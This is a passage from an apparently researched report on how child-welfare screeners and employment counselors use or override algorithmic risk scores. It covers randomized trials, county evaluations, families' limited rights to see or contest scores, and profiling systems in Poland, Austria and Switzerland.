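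These changes were small. Topics in the notes were barely better than chance at predicting whether a team had access to a score (AUC of about 0.55).

The benefit was concentrated in harder cases, which supports the researchers' account. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations for children whose notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear," about half of the sample, and did not change for the others. Some Allegheny screeners also said they used the score mainly when they were unsure. But the trial can't show that the number itself mattered. Any prompt to think about a family's history might have helped as much, and no teams received a written summary instead of a score.

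### Results by race and income

Only 170 children in the trial were Black. Without scores, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. With scores, the gap was 13 points smaller, but the 90 percent interval runs from a reduction of 31 points to an increase of 5.

The gap narrowed from 43 points to 2 among children with below-median scores. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 60, but its regression table gives 43.) Among higher-scoring children, it stayed at about 11 points. A team that saw a low score may have realized that a Black family's history was no more worrying than that of white families it usually left alone. But some of these comparisons include as few as 23 Black children, and the reduction was not statistically significant in the preregistered version of the analysis.

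Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) describes a "striking alignment" between its own results on race and those of Rittenhouse and colleagues' study and an earlier version of the Colorado trial. The Colorado trial included so few Black children that its results add little to the evidence from Allegheny.

The trial also compared harm across groups. Without scores, the index was higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls. Access to scores appeared to shrink each of these gaps by more than half, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported strong evidence that the gaps narrowed overall, but the researchers later traced that result to an error in their use of statistical software.

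Gaps in hospital records also depend on who seeks care and how doctors classify injuries. *Early predictors for maltreatment-related injuries in infancy and long-term mortality* covers 2.2 million infants. Those from high-income families were diagnosed with maltreatment at about half the rate of those from low-income families, but had injuries of undetermined cause at twice the rate. Doctors may have been less willing to record abuse in richer families. Such differences affect the comparison between rich and poor children more than the trial's main result, because random assignment spread rich and poor families across both groups.

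### Would the score alone have done better?

The trial had no group in which scores alone determined who was investigated, because such a rule would have broken state law. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated one. They took the children whose scores had been hidden from teams, ranked them by score, and treated the top 30 percent as investigated, about the share that teams had chosen to investigate. They then estimated each child's harm.

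| Actual decision | The score would investigate | The score would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the recorded harm | Assume that closing would have done no extra harm |
| Team closed | Try a range of possible benefits from a visit | Use the recorded harm |

The two cells where the team and the score disagree contain outcomes nobody observed, which is the selective labels problem again. The assumption in the top right cell favors the score, because some of those children presumably benefited from their visits.

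Even with this advantage, the score alone did no better than teams who could see scores, unless a visit was assumed to have a very large benefit. The teams came out slightly ahead, but well within the margin of error. The paper concludes that people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone, which is plausible given the generous assumption, but the simulation doesn't establish it. The simulation also can't show whether the score alone would beat workers alone, because its assumptions guarantee that the score does at least as well.

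The simulation's clearer result is that a rule based only on scores would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did. There was no sign that the rule would have reduced harm more. Cheng and colleagues' simulation for Allegheny similarly found a wider racial gap when decisions were based on the score alone.

The trial also provides evidence on whether a default like Allegheny's would have helped. When teams couldn't see the scores, children who scored 20 but had their referrals closed later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When teams could see the scores, the figure was about 0.1. Requiring an investigation of every child who scored 20 might therefore have protected some children whom workers missed without the score, but it would have added much less once workers had it. The difference between the two figures had a p-value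 of 0.07, so this evidence alone is too weak to justify abandoning a default.

### Before and after in Allegheny

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services awarded Stanford University a competitive contract to evaluate its screening tool. The county did not randomize access to the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. The comparison included only referrals that the county could choose to close.

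The evaluation counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, such as services, or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. It counted a closure as accurate if nobody reported the child again within that time. The table gives the percentages before and after the tool was introduced, not adjusted for changes in the families referred.

| Measure | All children | White children | Black children |
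|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations counted as accurate | 42.9 → 46.6 | 39.3 → 46.4 | 47.3 → 47.5 |
| Closures counted as accurate | 85.0 → 84.3 | 84.1 → 83.8 | 84.4 → 83.0 |
| Children investigated | 48.2 → 46.2 | 43.7 → 42.9 | 53.1 → 50.3 |

The accuracy of investigations rose by about 10 percentage points when the tool came into full use, then fell by about half a point a month. For Black children, the early gain faded, leaving no significant overall improvement. The evaluation estimates that the county made about 24 additional accurate investigations a month, nearly all of them of white children. Closures may have become slightly less accurate, although the county had also stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for many children aged 4 to 6.

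The tool did not obviously add to investigators' workload. The share of children investigated had been falling before the tool arrived and then leveled off, so it might have fallen further without the tool. The 11 screeners with enough referrals before and after the tool arrived did not become significantly more consistent with one another.

None of these measures shows whether children were safer. If an investigator visits a family, finds the child well and closes the case for good, the evaluation counts the visit as a mistake. If a hostile neighbor then makes a second call, the same visit counts as a success. If a child suffers unnoticed after a case is closed, the decision to close it counts as accurate.

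Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2023 evaluation of the tool's second version followed children for 180 days. The chance that a closed case was followed by another report that led to services fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 41 percent. Screeners may have been closing safer cases, but the pandemic also kept many children away from the teachers who might have reported them. The researchers adjusted for the pandemic period but had no comparison group for closed referrals, because the county must investigate every abuse report.

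Placements within 180 days fell by 33 percent after investigations of referrals screened with the tool. They also fell by 33 percent after investigations of abuse reports, which the county did not use the tool to screen. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the tool made children safer.

### More intervention for high-scoring children

In a second randomized trial, access to a score did change decisions. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. The trial gave supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

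Fewer later referrals are a good sign, but the extra placements could explain part of the drop, since a child who has left home is less likely to be reported for something that happens there. The Colorado and Northampton trials also concern different decisions. A team choosing whom to investigate may reasonably give little weight to history when the new allegation is minor, while a supervisor reviewing a case may have more reason to act on a long record.

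### What hospital records leave out

Injuries are an incomplete measure of maltreatment, because a child who goes hungry or lives in fear may never be recorded as injured. According to *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*, 70 percent of the children studied had no documented injury before doctors diagnosed maltreatment.

Hospital records also omit most of the harm an investigation can do, such as a child's fear of removal or a parent's lost job. Investigated families bear this burden, while Colorado families whose referrals the county closes often never learn that anyone reported them. If scores led teams to investigate fewer low-scoring Black families, those families benefited even if their children's injuries did not change, but hospital records may not show that benefit.

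Grimon and Mills's cost-benefit calculation also leaves out these effects. It compares about $1.25 million in public savings, from an estimated 20 fewer children suffering extreme harm, with about $280,000 to develop and run the tool for two years. Leaving out the effects of investigations is defensible in Colorado, where the number of investigations stayed about the same, but it would not be in a county where a score led to more investigations or, as in Northampton, more placements. A future trial could measure some of these effects by surveying parents and children in both groups, including those who were not investigated.

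## Can a family learn of its score and contest it?

A family in Allegheny County can't find out its screening score or appeal it. It can contest only what the county does later, such as a finding of abuse or a removal. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the county does not tell families or their lawyers their scores. This seems to be the general practice. Anjana Samant, a lawyer at the ACLU, told the ABA Journal that the organization did not know of any agency that gave investigated parents or their lawyers the score.

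Outsiders can rarely connect a score to a family either. Family court hearings in the county are closed and the records are sealed, so the Associated Press could not identify any family that the tool had recommended for investigation.

### From the call to the courtroom

Suppose the county investigates the hypothetical father on Medicaid whose clinic visits raised his score from 11 to 13. The caseworker must tell him the allegations at their first contact, because federal law makes this a condition of child protection grants to states. The law does not mention scores, and the caseworker hasn't seen his score.

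| Stage in Pennsylvania | What the parent learns | What the parent can contest |
|---|---|---|
| The county closes the call | Often nothing | Nothing |
| The county investigates | The allegations | Entry to the home, by refusing until a judge orders it |
| The county makes a finding of child abuse | The finding | The finding, within 90 days |
| The county goes to court | The petition and the evidence | The evidence, with a lawyer |

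The 90-day appeal may not help this father, because it covers findings of child abuse as the state defines it, and the tool mostly screens reports of neglect that fall outside that definition. If the caseworker finds food in the kitchen and closes the case, he has nothing to appeal. But the referral stays in the county's data, where it can raise his score if somebody calls again.

If the case goes to court, the judge will hear evidence about things such as the child's meals and clothes. The score plays no part in the hearing, although it may have helped cause the investigation that produced this evidence.

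### Why nobody can appeal an override

To appeal a decision, a parent usually has to show that the agency broke a rule, but few legal rules constrain the screener. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services points out that the county can investigate or dismiss these referrals at its discretion. A parent therefore can't argue that the law required the screener to close the call.

Suppose the father with the private therapist scores 11. The county's software sets the default decision to close, but the screener overrides it and sends an investigator. The father doesn't know the default was to close. If he did, and objected to the visit on that basis, the county could answer that the tool is only advisory.

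If a screener followed a score that was too high, the county could tell the parent that the score was only one factor in the decision. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, told the ABA Journal that the score is "one piece of many" in a review by a caseworker and supervisor. That fairly describes the policy, but a worker's freedom to disagree with the tool, which is supposed to protect families from its mistakes, also makes those mistakes harder to challenge. A parent would have to prove that the score changed the worker's decision, which researchers with full access to the county's data have struggled to establish.

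Families are even less likely to contest a downward override. The parents probably welcome the decision, if they ever hear of it. The child has a reason to object but has no lawyer at this stage, and a teacher who is still worried can only call in another report.

### The Hackneys and "the machine"

The best-known challenge to the tool comes from Andrew and Lauren Hackney, the couple whose lawyer complained to the Justice Department. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) relies on their lawsuit to describe the case. Much of this account is one-sided because the county does not comment on pending litigation.

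In October 2021 the Hackneys took their seven-month-old daughter to a pediatrician because she was refusing her bottle, and then to a hospital, which treated her for dehydration and malnutrition. On November 10 the state hotline referred to the county a report that both parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed to eat. A caseworker who visited five days later recorded two or three feedings a day, but the family says there were six to nine. On November 17 a supervisor applied for emergency custody, and the next day the county took the baby.

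According to their lawyer, the Hackneys asked a caseworker how they could get their daughter back and were told that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk." NCCPR (2023) notes that they hadn't known about the tool until then.

The remark seems to conflict with the county's rules, which keep the score from caseworkers. The caseworker may have learned of the label anyway or guessed it, or the lawyer's secondhand account may be inexact. No public record gives the family's score. The referral described a baby in medical care whose parents were struggling to feed her, which would have alarmed most screeners even without a score. Even if the score was high, it may not have changed the decision to investigate.

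The number of feedings probably mattered more to the removal than the score did, and the parents could dispute that number in court, though not the label. A parent who believes a machine has already judged the family may also see little point in disputing anything else.

In January 2024 a family court judge let the county seek a permanent placement with the foster parents. On February 29 the Hackneys sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors, alleging disability discrimination and due process violations. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* says the foster parents had adopted the girl by then, but Ward reported a hearing on permanent custody was still two months away.

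By April 2026 a federal judge had refused to dismiss the suit, according to NCCPR. The ruling lets the case go forward but doesn't mean the court has accepted the couple's account. NCCPR predicts that the algorithm will also be on trial if the parties don't settle. That may be too hopeful, since the Hackneys could win by proving that caseworkers acted on stereotypes, whatever the tool's score was. But they might finally learn their score through the exchange of evidence before a trial.

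### Correcting the records

A parent who can't see a score might still want to correct the data behind it, but would have to guess which records the model used and which were wrong. In 2017 the county's data warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, drawn from 29 program areas, according to the Associated Press (2017).

Some of the data sources have their own correction procedures. Federal privacy rules, for example, let patients ask a clinic to amend a medical record. But a parent who gets a wrong diagnosis removed has no way to check that the correction has reached the data warehouse. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds the groups behind the ACLU's audit, lists the lack of any way to amend past data among the tool's design flaws in its summary of the audit.

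Keeping scores secret from families can remove a check on errors. The technical fault displayed wrong scores until February 2019. Screeners could compare a score with the file, but families never saw the scores, so they could not have reported the problem.

Many parents would instead object to the county counting records that are accurate. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023), which worked on the audit, objects that some of the variables cast permanent suspicion on families. A father who saw a counselor ten years ago can't correct that entry, because it is true. Only a change to the model, such as an expiry date for old records, would help him.

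Lenders show that disclosing scores is workable on a large scale. In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit score must disclose the score and the main factors behind it, and the applicant can dispute errors in the underlying report. These rules don't cover a score that a county computes from its own files.

### The case for secrecy

The county withholds the score from investigators to avoid biasing them, and the same reasoning applies to judges. A judge who learns that a family scored 20 may mistake the score for evidence of something the parents did. Parents' lawyers should also worry about judges seeing scores, because if low scores became admissible as evidence for parents, high scores would be hard to keep out.

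Confidentiality is a second reason. A child's score can draw on the records of any adult on the referral, so explaining it to a mother might reveal that her former partner had been in drug treatment. Telling families about calls the county closed could also expose the caller, since a father who learns that somebody reported him last Tuesday may work out that it was his sister.

Robin Frank, the Hackneys' family lawyer, argues in the Associated Press' *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* that families should have a right to everything in their file. Richard Wexler, who runs NCCPR, complains that agencies list the data they use but not the weights. This is only partly true of Allegheny, which has offered the second version's weights on request. But a lawyer can do little with the weights without the values the model used for the client.

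The risk of prejudice is a good reason to keep scores out of a hearing, but a much weaker reason to keep them from the parents' lawyer, who already handles confidential material and has no interest in showing the judge a damaging number. A county could tell the lawyer the score and which child it was for, and share the client's own data with other people's records removed, so that someone outside the agency could catch errors. This would help only families whose cases reach court, and most investigations never do.

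### What parents and communities said

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including families involved in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions largely because they distrusted the child welfare system that would use them. The paper suggests that greater transparency and better communication could make people more comfortable. Two of its coauthors helped develop the Allegheny tool, so they had a stake in that conclusion.

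*Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), by Stapleton and colleagues, examines whether agencies should use such models at all. It reports on the seven workshops that the county later summarized, held with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants feared that the models would perpetuate or worsen existing problems. They proposed other uses of data that would support families, and remedies that needed little or no technology.

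Both studies recruited people willing to spend hours discussing the subject, so neither can show what most investigated parents think. Much of the difference between them probably comes from the questions. People asked how to improve a tool will suggest improvements, even if they might have said no when asked whether they wanted one. Neither study tested what happens when a parent receives a score.

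Many parents don't know that they have a score to contest. A study of New York City's system, published by Just Tech, drew on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents and more than 1,300 pages of public records. It found that families didn't know the agency was using intimate details of their lives to calculate risk scores. Thirteen parents are too few to measure how common this is, but the finding is unsurprising because the system doesn't notify anyone.

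### What US law requires

The Constitution's due process clause requires fair procedures when the government takes away a person's liberty or property. Since *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a state seeking to permanently end a parent's rights has had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. A screening score comes much earlier, and an agency can argue that a decision to investigate takes away neither liberty nor property. No US court appears to have ordered an agency to show a family its screening score.

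Courts have been more willing to examine formulas that directly reduce a benefit. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho ruled that the state had violated due process by using an unreliable formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Those adults could point to money they had lost, while a parent would have to show harm from the visit itself or from something that resulted from it.

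One such consequence is a listing on a child abuse registry. KERA's *Texas took this Dallas couple's newborn baby for 3 weeks* (2026) reports that a Texas judge found the state's child welfare agency had violated the constitutional rights of a couple whose suit challenges their placement on the registry. Parents can also sue over the removal itself, as a couple did in *Scholl v. Pavilonis* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, after Allegheny caseworkers took their two-day-old baby.

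Pennsylvania parents also have protection against forced home visits. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs probable cause before a judge can order a parent to let caseworkers in. Community Legal Services, a Philadelphia legal aid group, had argued in the case that the mere possibility of a child being "in need of services" was too vague a standard. The ruling did not concern a predictive score, but a score is a weak basis for probable cause because it reflects a family's history, not what is happening in the house. Many parents let caseworkers in anyway because they fear how a refusal will look.

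Disability law offers a more direct way to challenge the score. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers child welfare agencies, as does Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bars discrimination by programs that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule under Section 504 forbids these agencies to base decisions on stereotypes or generalizations about disabled parents. It also requires them to assess parenting ability individually, based on objective evidence.

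The rule's child welfare provisions don't mention risk scores. A parent could argue that a model that counts any past use of mental health services makes the kind of generalization the rule forbids. The county could reply that the score does not assess anyone's parenting and that a worker considers each family individually before acting. A court's decision might depend on how often workers depart from the score, so findings about overrides could be used as evidence.

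These laws have often failed parents. Several states, including Pennsylvania, do not accept a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act as a defense when the state moves to end parental rights, according to *Disability Rights & the Family Regulation System* (2026). The ACLU of Connecticut describes a case in which the state's courts refused to consider a couple's disability claims and a federal court then dismissed their suit in 2019. *Unaccommodated*, a law review article, reports that parents with intellectual disabilities are more than three times as likely to lose their parental rights as parents without a disability.

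President Trump's November 2025 executive order, "Fostering the Future for American Children and Families," instructs the Department of Health and Human Services to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI in recruiting and keeping foster caregivers, matching children with them and directing federal funds. It does not mention hotline screening or give families a right to see their scores.

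State laws on automated decisions mostly require agencies to keep track of their systems. Since 2023, Connecticut has required a public inventory of the AI that state agencies use and checks for discrimination. California passed a law that year requiring an inventory of high-risk systems, but it covers state agencies, and counties run child welfare there. Parents can learn from an inventory that a tool exists, but not what it calculated about their family.

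### What EU law would add

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. An agency must tell people that it is using such a system to help make decisions about them, and anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in it. This would give a parent much of the information Allegheny withholds, though not necessarily the score itself.

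It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers child protection screening. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A tool like the one researchers developed for Danish municipalities helps decide which families to examine, and a municipality could argue that this does not concern eligibility. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that May to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems on this list. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply.

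EU data protection law gives people extra rights when a decision is based solely on automated processing. A worker's involvement would normally take a case outside that rule. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If courts apply the same reasoning to child protection, a family would have stronger rights against an agency whose workers nearly always follow the score than against one whose workers often override it.

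## Why did employment counselors rarely override jobseeker profiles?

Many public employment services profile jobseekers, sorting them by their prospects of finding work to decide what help to offer. From 2014 to 2019, Poland required all its local employment offices to do this with the same software. Counselors could change the result, but they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases in the system's first months, according to official figures.

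The reform was partly intended to limit counselors' discretion. Polish law had previously given priority to broad groups, such as the long-term unemployed and single parents, that covered around 90 percent of unemployed people, so counselors largely chose for themselves whom to help. The labor ministry wanted a uniform tool to make these choices less subjective, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the Algorithms Misleading?").

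### How a jobseeker got a profile

The software filled in eight of the questionnaire's 24 answers from the registration record, which included the jobseeker's age, sex, education and time out of work. The counselor entered the other sixteen after talking to the jobseeker. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects.

Jobseekers could score up to 155 points across two dimensions. "Distance from the labor market" covered obstacles such as having a disability or living in a remote place. "Readiness" covered motivation, including why the person had registered and what they were doing to find work. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstructed the scoring from leaked files and material that the ministry released after losing a court case.

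| Profile | Total points | Help available | Share of unemployed people, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 22 | Job placement, with other help in "justified" cases | About 2% |
| II | 23 to 59 | Job placement, counseling, training, apprenticeships, business grants, subsidized jobs | 63–68% |
| III | 60 or more | Two optional programs or outsourced services, both rarely available | 29–35% |

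Profile III had one advantage. Registering as unemployed in Poland brought free health insurance, and people in this profile could keep it without having to look for work.

The designers chose the size of each group in advance, aiming for 20, 60 and 20 percent in one version and 15, 70 and 15 in another. They also adjusted the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how closely answers vary together. They did not check whether people with more points took longer to find a job. A counselor who doubted a profile therefore had no evidence about how often such profiles were right.

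Suppose a 52-year-old woman comes in for profiling. Her score is the sum of the real point values, with her remaining answers scoring zero.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Registration record: female (1), over 49 (5), lower-secondary education (8), out of work for over two years (6), no foreign language (7) | 27 |
| Lives in a remote village | 5 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance (4) and would not register if she had it already (4) | 8 |
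| Has not prepared a job application in the past month | 4 |
| Thinks the office should find her a job | 7 |
| Wants to work to secure a pension | 2 |
| Would accept the minimum wage under certain conditions | 1 |
| **Total so far** | **54** |

The counselor then asks when she could start work, and she says as soon as somebody can look after her mother during the day. If the counselor enters "immediately," which scores 0, she stays at 54 points and gets profile II. Entering that she can't say adds 8 points, which puts her at 62 and in profile III, with almost no chance of training. Her registration record alone was worth 27 points, so nothing she said could have put her in profile I.

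### What it took to change a profile

Counselors who disagreed with a jobseeker's profile had to type a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, which draws on fieldwork in Polish employment offices, identify this requirement as one reason counselors were reluctant to override profiles. A highlighted message also warned counselors that the system recorded every change and that the ministry could inspect the changes.

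Counselors also had little time for each person. In 2014, each counselor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. The average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each answer the counselor had to enter. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. Many counselors may not have learned enough about a person in that time to disagree with the profile.

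In November 2014, the ministry tried to make overrides easier by adding a list of ready-made justifications. Overrides probably became more common in later years, but they stayed below 4 percent, so the effort of typing a reason can't have been the only obstacle.

Counselors often had little to gain from an override. Moving someone from profile III to profile II made them eligible for programs with few places and gave the counselor more work. Some offices saw people in profile II as often as once a week and those in profile III as rarely as twice a year. One counselor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that not having to look after people in profile III was "a big plus," because it left more time for those the counselor could help. Staff tended to believe that most people in profile III had registered only for the insurance.

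Offices could also favor promising candidates without changing anyone's profile, because the law let them offer some of profile II's programs to people in profile I in exceptional cases. Offices received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, if more of their clients found work after a program. One manager described using the exception to choose motivated clients who would improve the office's results.

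Jobseekers were in no position to ask for a correction because they could not appeal the profile or see which answers the counselor had entered. Some did not know they had been profiled.

In a 2019 survey of counselors from 190 offices, 58 percent said they usually or always changed a profile they thought was wrong, while 33 percent said they usually or always left it alone. Yet the override rate was below 4 percent, which suggests that counselors seldom thought a profile was wrong. They may also have overstated how often they intervened, or dealt with problems before the software produced a profile.

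### Disagreement hidden in the answers

Counselors had a good deal of control over the answers. They asked most questions in an open-ended way, then chose an answer from a fixed list that the ministry advised them not to show the jobseeker. The question about obstacles to finding work had more than 20 possible answers, but none for homelessness or a criminal record, and no "other" option.

Counselors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they handled homeless clients. One chose "too much competition" if the client's main problem was having no address, and "lack of job search skills" if it was personal hygiene. Another looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

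The first two approaches may be honest attempts to fit a complicated life into a short list. In the third, the counselor starts with the profile they want and can often get it by interpreting an ambiguous reply, as with the woman who could start work once her mother had care. The file then shows the worker and the tool in agreement, as with the SDM checklist in child protection.

Counselors often had opportunities to do this. In the 2019 survey, 82 percent of counselors said they reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61 percent said they heard answers that were not on the list at least that often. Nobody has measured how often counselors were aiming for a particular profile.

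In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) draw a similar explanation from interviews, documents and statistics. Counselors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. The researchers attribute this reluctance partly to policy and to how the offices were run, and partly to counselors' ways of working around the system without openly correcting it.

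Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found in internal reports that the ministry's analysts proposed testing the tool by relying on counselors' intuition and treating each override as a sign of a wrong profile. Because there were few overrides and no mass opposition from staff, the analysts considered the tool to be working. Yet according to one of the same reports, staff avoided making corrections. Under those conditions, an override rate can't validate the tool, just as Allegheny's much higher rate can't show that its tool was bad.

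### The audit, the court rulings and abolition

Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights group, summarized its report on the system. The report used statistics from 100 employment offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. The group called the profiling criteria discriminatory and asked for a right to appeal. It also sued the ministry for refusing to disclose the algorithm, and an administrative court in Warsaw ruled in its favor in April 2016. Researchers obtained the scoring through that ruling.

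Poland's human rights commissioner then took the profiling rules to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal held that the types of personal data used for profiling had to be listed in a statute, but the government had listed them only in a ministerial regulation. Parliament could in principle have fixed this by passing a law with the same list.

The Supreme Audit Office found that excluding profile III jobseekers from most programs was "discriminating" and contrary to equal treatment, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report. It also concluded that the lack of support had helped keep this group unemployed. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

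The counselors' power to override did little to answer these objections. In theory, a counselor could have overridden the score for anyone it had wrongly excluded, but the audit concerned the hundreds of thousands of people who stayed in profile III. They would have received little help even if the profiling had been perfectly accurate.

### Austria's "second opinion"

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system that was closer to the predictive risk models used in child welfare. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, documented its variables and the function that estimates each person's chances. The model calculates an "integration chance" from a person's work history and personal characteristics, and work history has the most influence. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* explains that the model has separate versions for people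 with incomplete or fragmented records, such as immigrants and young adults.

The model predicts jobseekers' short-term and long-term chances of finding work. It puts people with a good chance of finding work within about half a year in the high group, those with poor prospects over two years in the low group, and everyone else in the middle group. Characteristics such as sex, care duties and citizenship can change the estimate, which made the model controversial.

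Suppose, using invented figures, that the high group requires a short-term chance of at least 60 percent and that a long-term chance below 30 percent puts a person in the low group. A mother returning to work has a short-term chance of 35 percent and a long-term chance of 28 percent, so she is in the low group. Her recorded care duties lowered the long-term estimate by 6 percentage points. Without them, it would be 34 percent and she would be in the middle group. If her counselor learns that a grandmother has just moved in to look after the children, the counselor has good reason to treat the mother as a middle-group client.

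The difference would matter to her because AMS planned to have outside advisers give people with low chances the more intensive support they needed, so that its own counselors would have more time for the middle group. AMS expected this to make its spending on programs more efficient.

*Algorithmic Profiling*, a later evaluation of the Austrian model, casts doubt on that expectation. It found no systematic evidence that programs worked less well for people with low predicted chances than for those with medium ones, so moving resources from the low group to the middle group would not produce the expected gains. Even if a prediction is correct, a counselor may have good reason to resist how the agency uses it, because the model estimates whether a person will find work, not how much a training course would help.

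Staff training slides from AMS (2020) describe the score as a "second opinion" and say that counselors make the decision, with two exceptions. Fixed AMS rules determine some classifications, such as those of young people or people with a promised job. In other cases, a separate "prospects check" may produce a different result from the counselor's. Counselors were therefore less free to disagree than the phrase "second opinion" suggests.

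*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) linked the system to austerity politics because its purpose was to make counseling and programs more efficient. A summary of the team's longer study from the Austrian Academy of Sciences says the algorithm would have far-reaching consequences for counselors, the agency and jobseekers. There is no long record of overrides to test the agency's promise of discretion, because the AMS was still planning to introduce the system nationwide in May 2022, according to *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022).

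In Austria, how much discretion counselors would really have also became a legal question. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that decision aside and sent the case back. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, an override rate as low as Poland's would weaken an agency's claim that its counselors decide for themselves.

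### Counselors who disregarded the prediction

A Swiss experiment produced nearly the opposite result to Poland's. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a trial in which a random half of the caseworkers in several employment offices received a system to help them choose programs for their clients, while the other half worked as before. Both groups kept full discretion. The trial covered 35,390 jobseekers in 2005, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*.

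Caseworkers largely ignored the predictions, and access to the system had no effect on which programs they chose. Because of the random assignment, this is much better evidence about the system's influence than an override rate, which can't distinguish caseworkers who were influenced from those who already agreed. The trial can't show whether ignoring the predictions was a mistake, because too few caseworkers followed them for researchers to see how their clients fared.

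A Polish counselor who did nothing accepted the profile, whereas Swiss caseworkers could carry on choosing programs as before. Dislike of the system doesn't explain why the two countries' results differed, because Polish counselors were critical of theirs too. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* notes that caseworkers seemed hostile to such systems wherever agencies had tried them.

More recent evidence from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, suggests that counselors can have good reason to depart from a risk score. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared letting an algorithm, counselors or jobseekers themselves decide who gets job search counseling. The employment service used the algorithm for only a small fraction of the people studied. Counselors appeared to have valuable information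 about jobseekers that the score lacked. If that is true elsewhere, an agency whose counselors almost never depart from the score is probably failing to use some of what they know.

Administrative records don't show whether counselors use that knowledge when they accept a score, so researchers also have to study how counselors work. *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) examines how counselors in Portugal perceived and used a risk assessment.

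### Why the rates differ

A default result probably makes overrides rarer, but it isn't enough to produce a rate as low as Poland's. Allegheny's hotline also had a default, yet staff there declined to investigate at least a quarter of flagged referrals. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Allegheny's cover only high-risk referrals and Poland's cover every profile, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

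An important difference between the systems is who supplies the facts. Polish counselors entered two-thirds of the answers themselves, while Allegheny's screeners could not change the records behind a score. California's child protection workers, who fill in the SDM form themselves, also rarely overrode it. Three systems are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that workers would rather change an answer than challenge a result.

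Allegheny staff also had a practical reason to resist the tool's high-risk default, because following it used up one of a limited number of investigations. In Poland, by contrast, accepting profile III saved the counselor time. Override rates may therefore depend as much on which decision creates work as on how much workers trust the score.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on Polish counselors into policy, organization, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research neglected these conditions and concentrated on mental shortcuts that lead people to rely too much on computers. The Polish evidence supports that criticism, because a counselor with five minutes, a warning on the screen and no programs to offer might accept nearly every profile without trusting any of them.

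## How do caseworkers use discretion over homelessness priority scores?

Caseworkers in homelessness services rank people on a waiting list for a small number of homes, so the trade-off between clients is more direct than in child welfare screening. A hotline screener who sends one more family for investigation doesn't usually know which other family will go without a visit.

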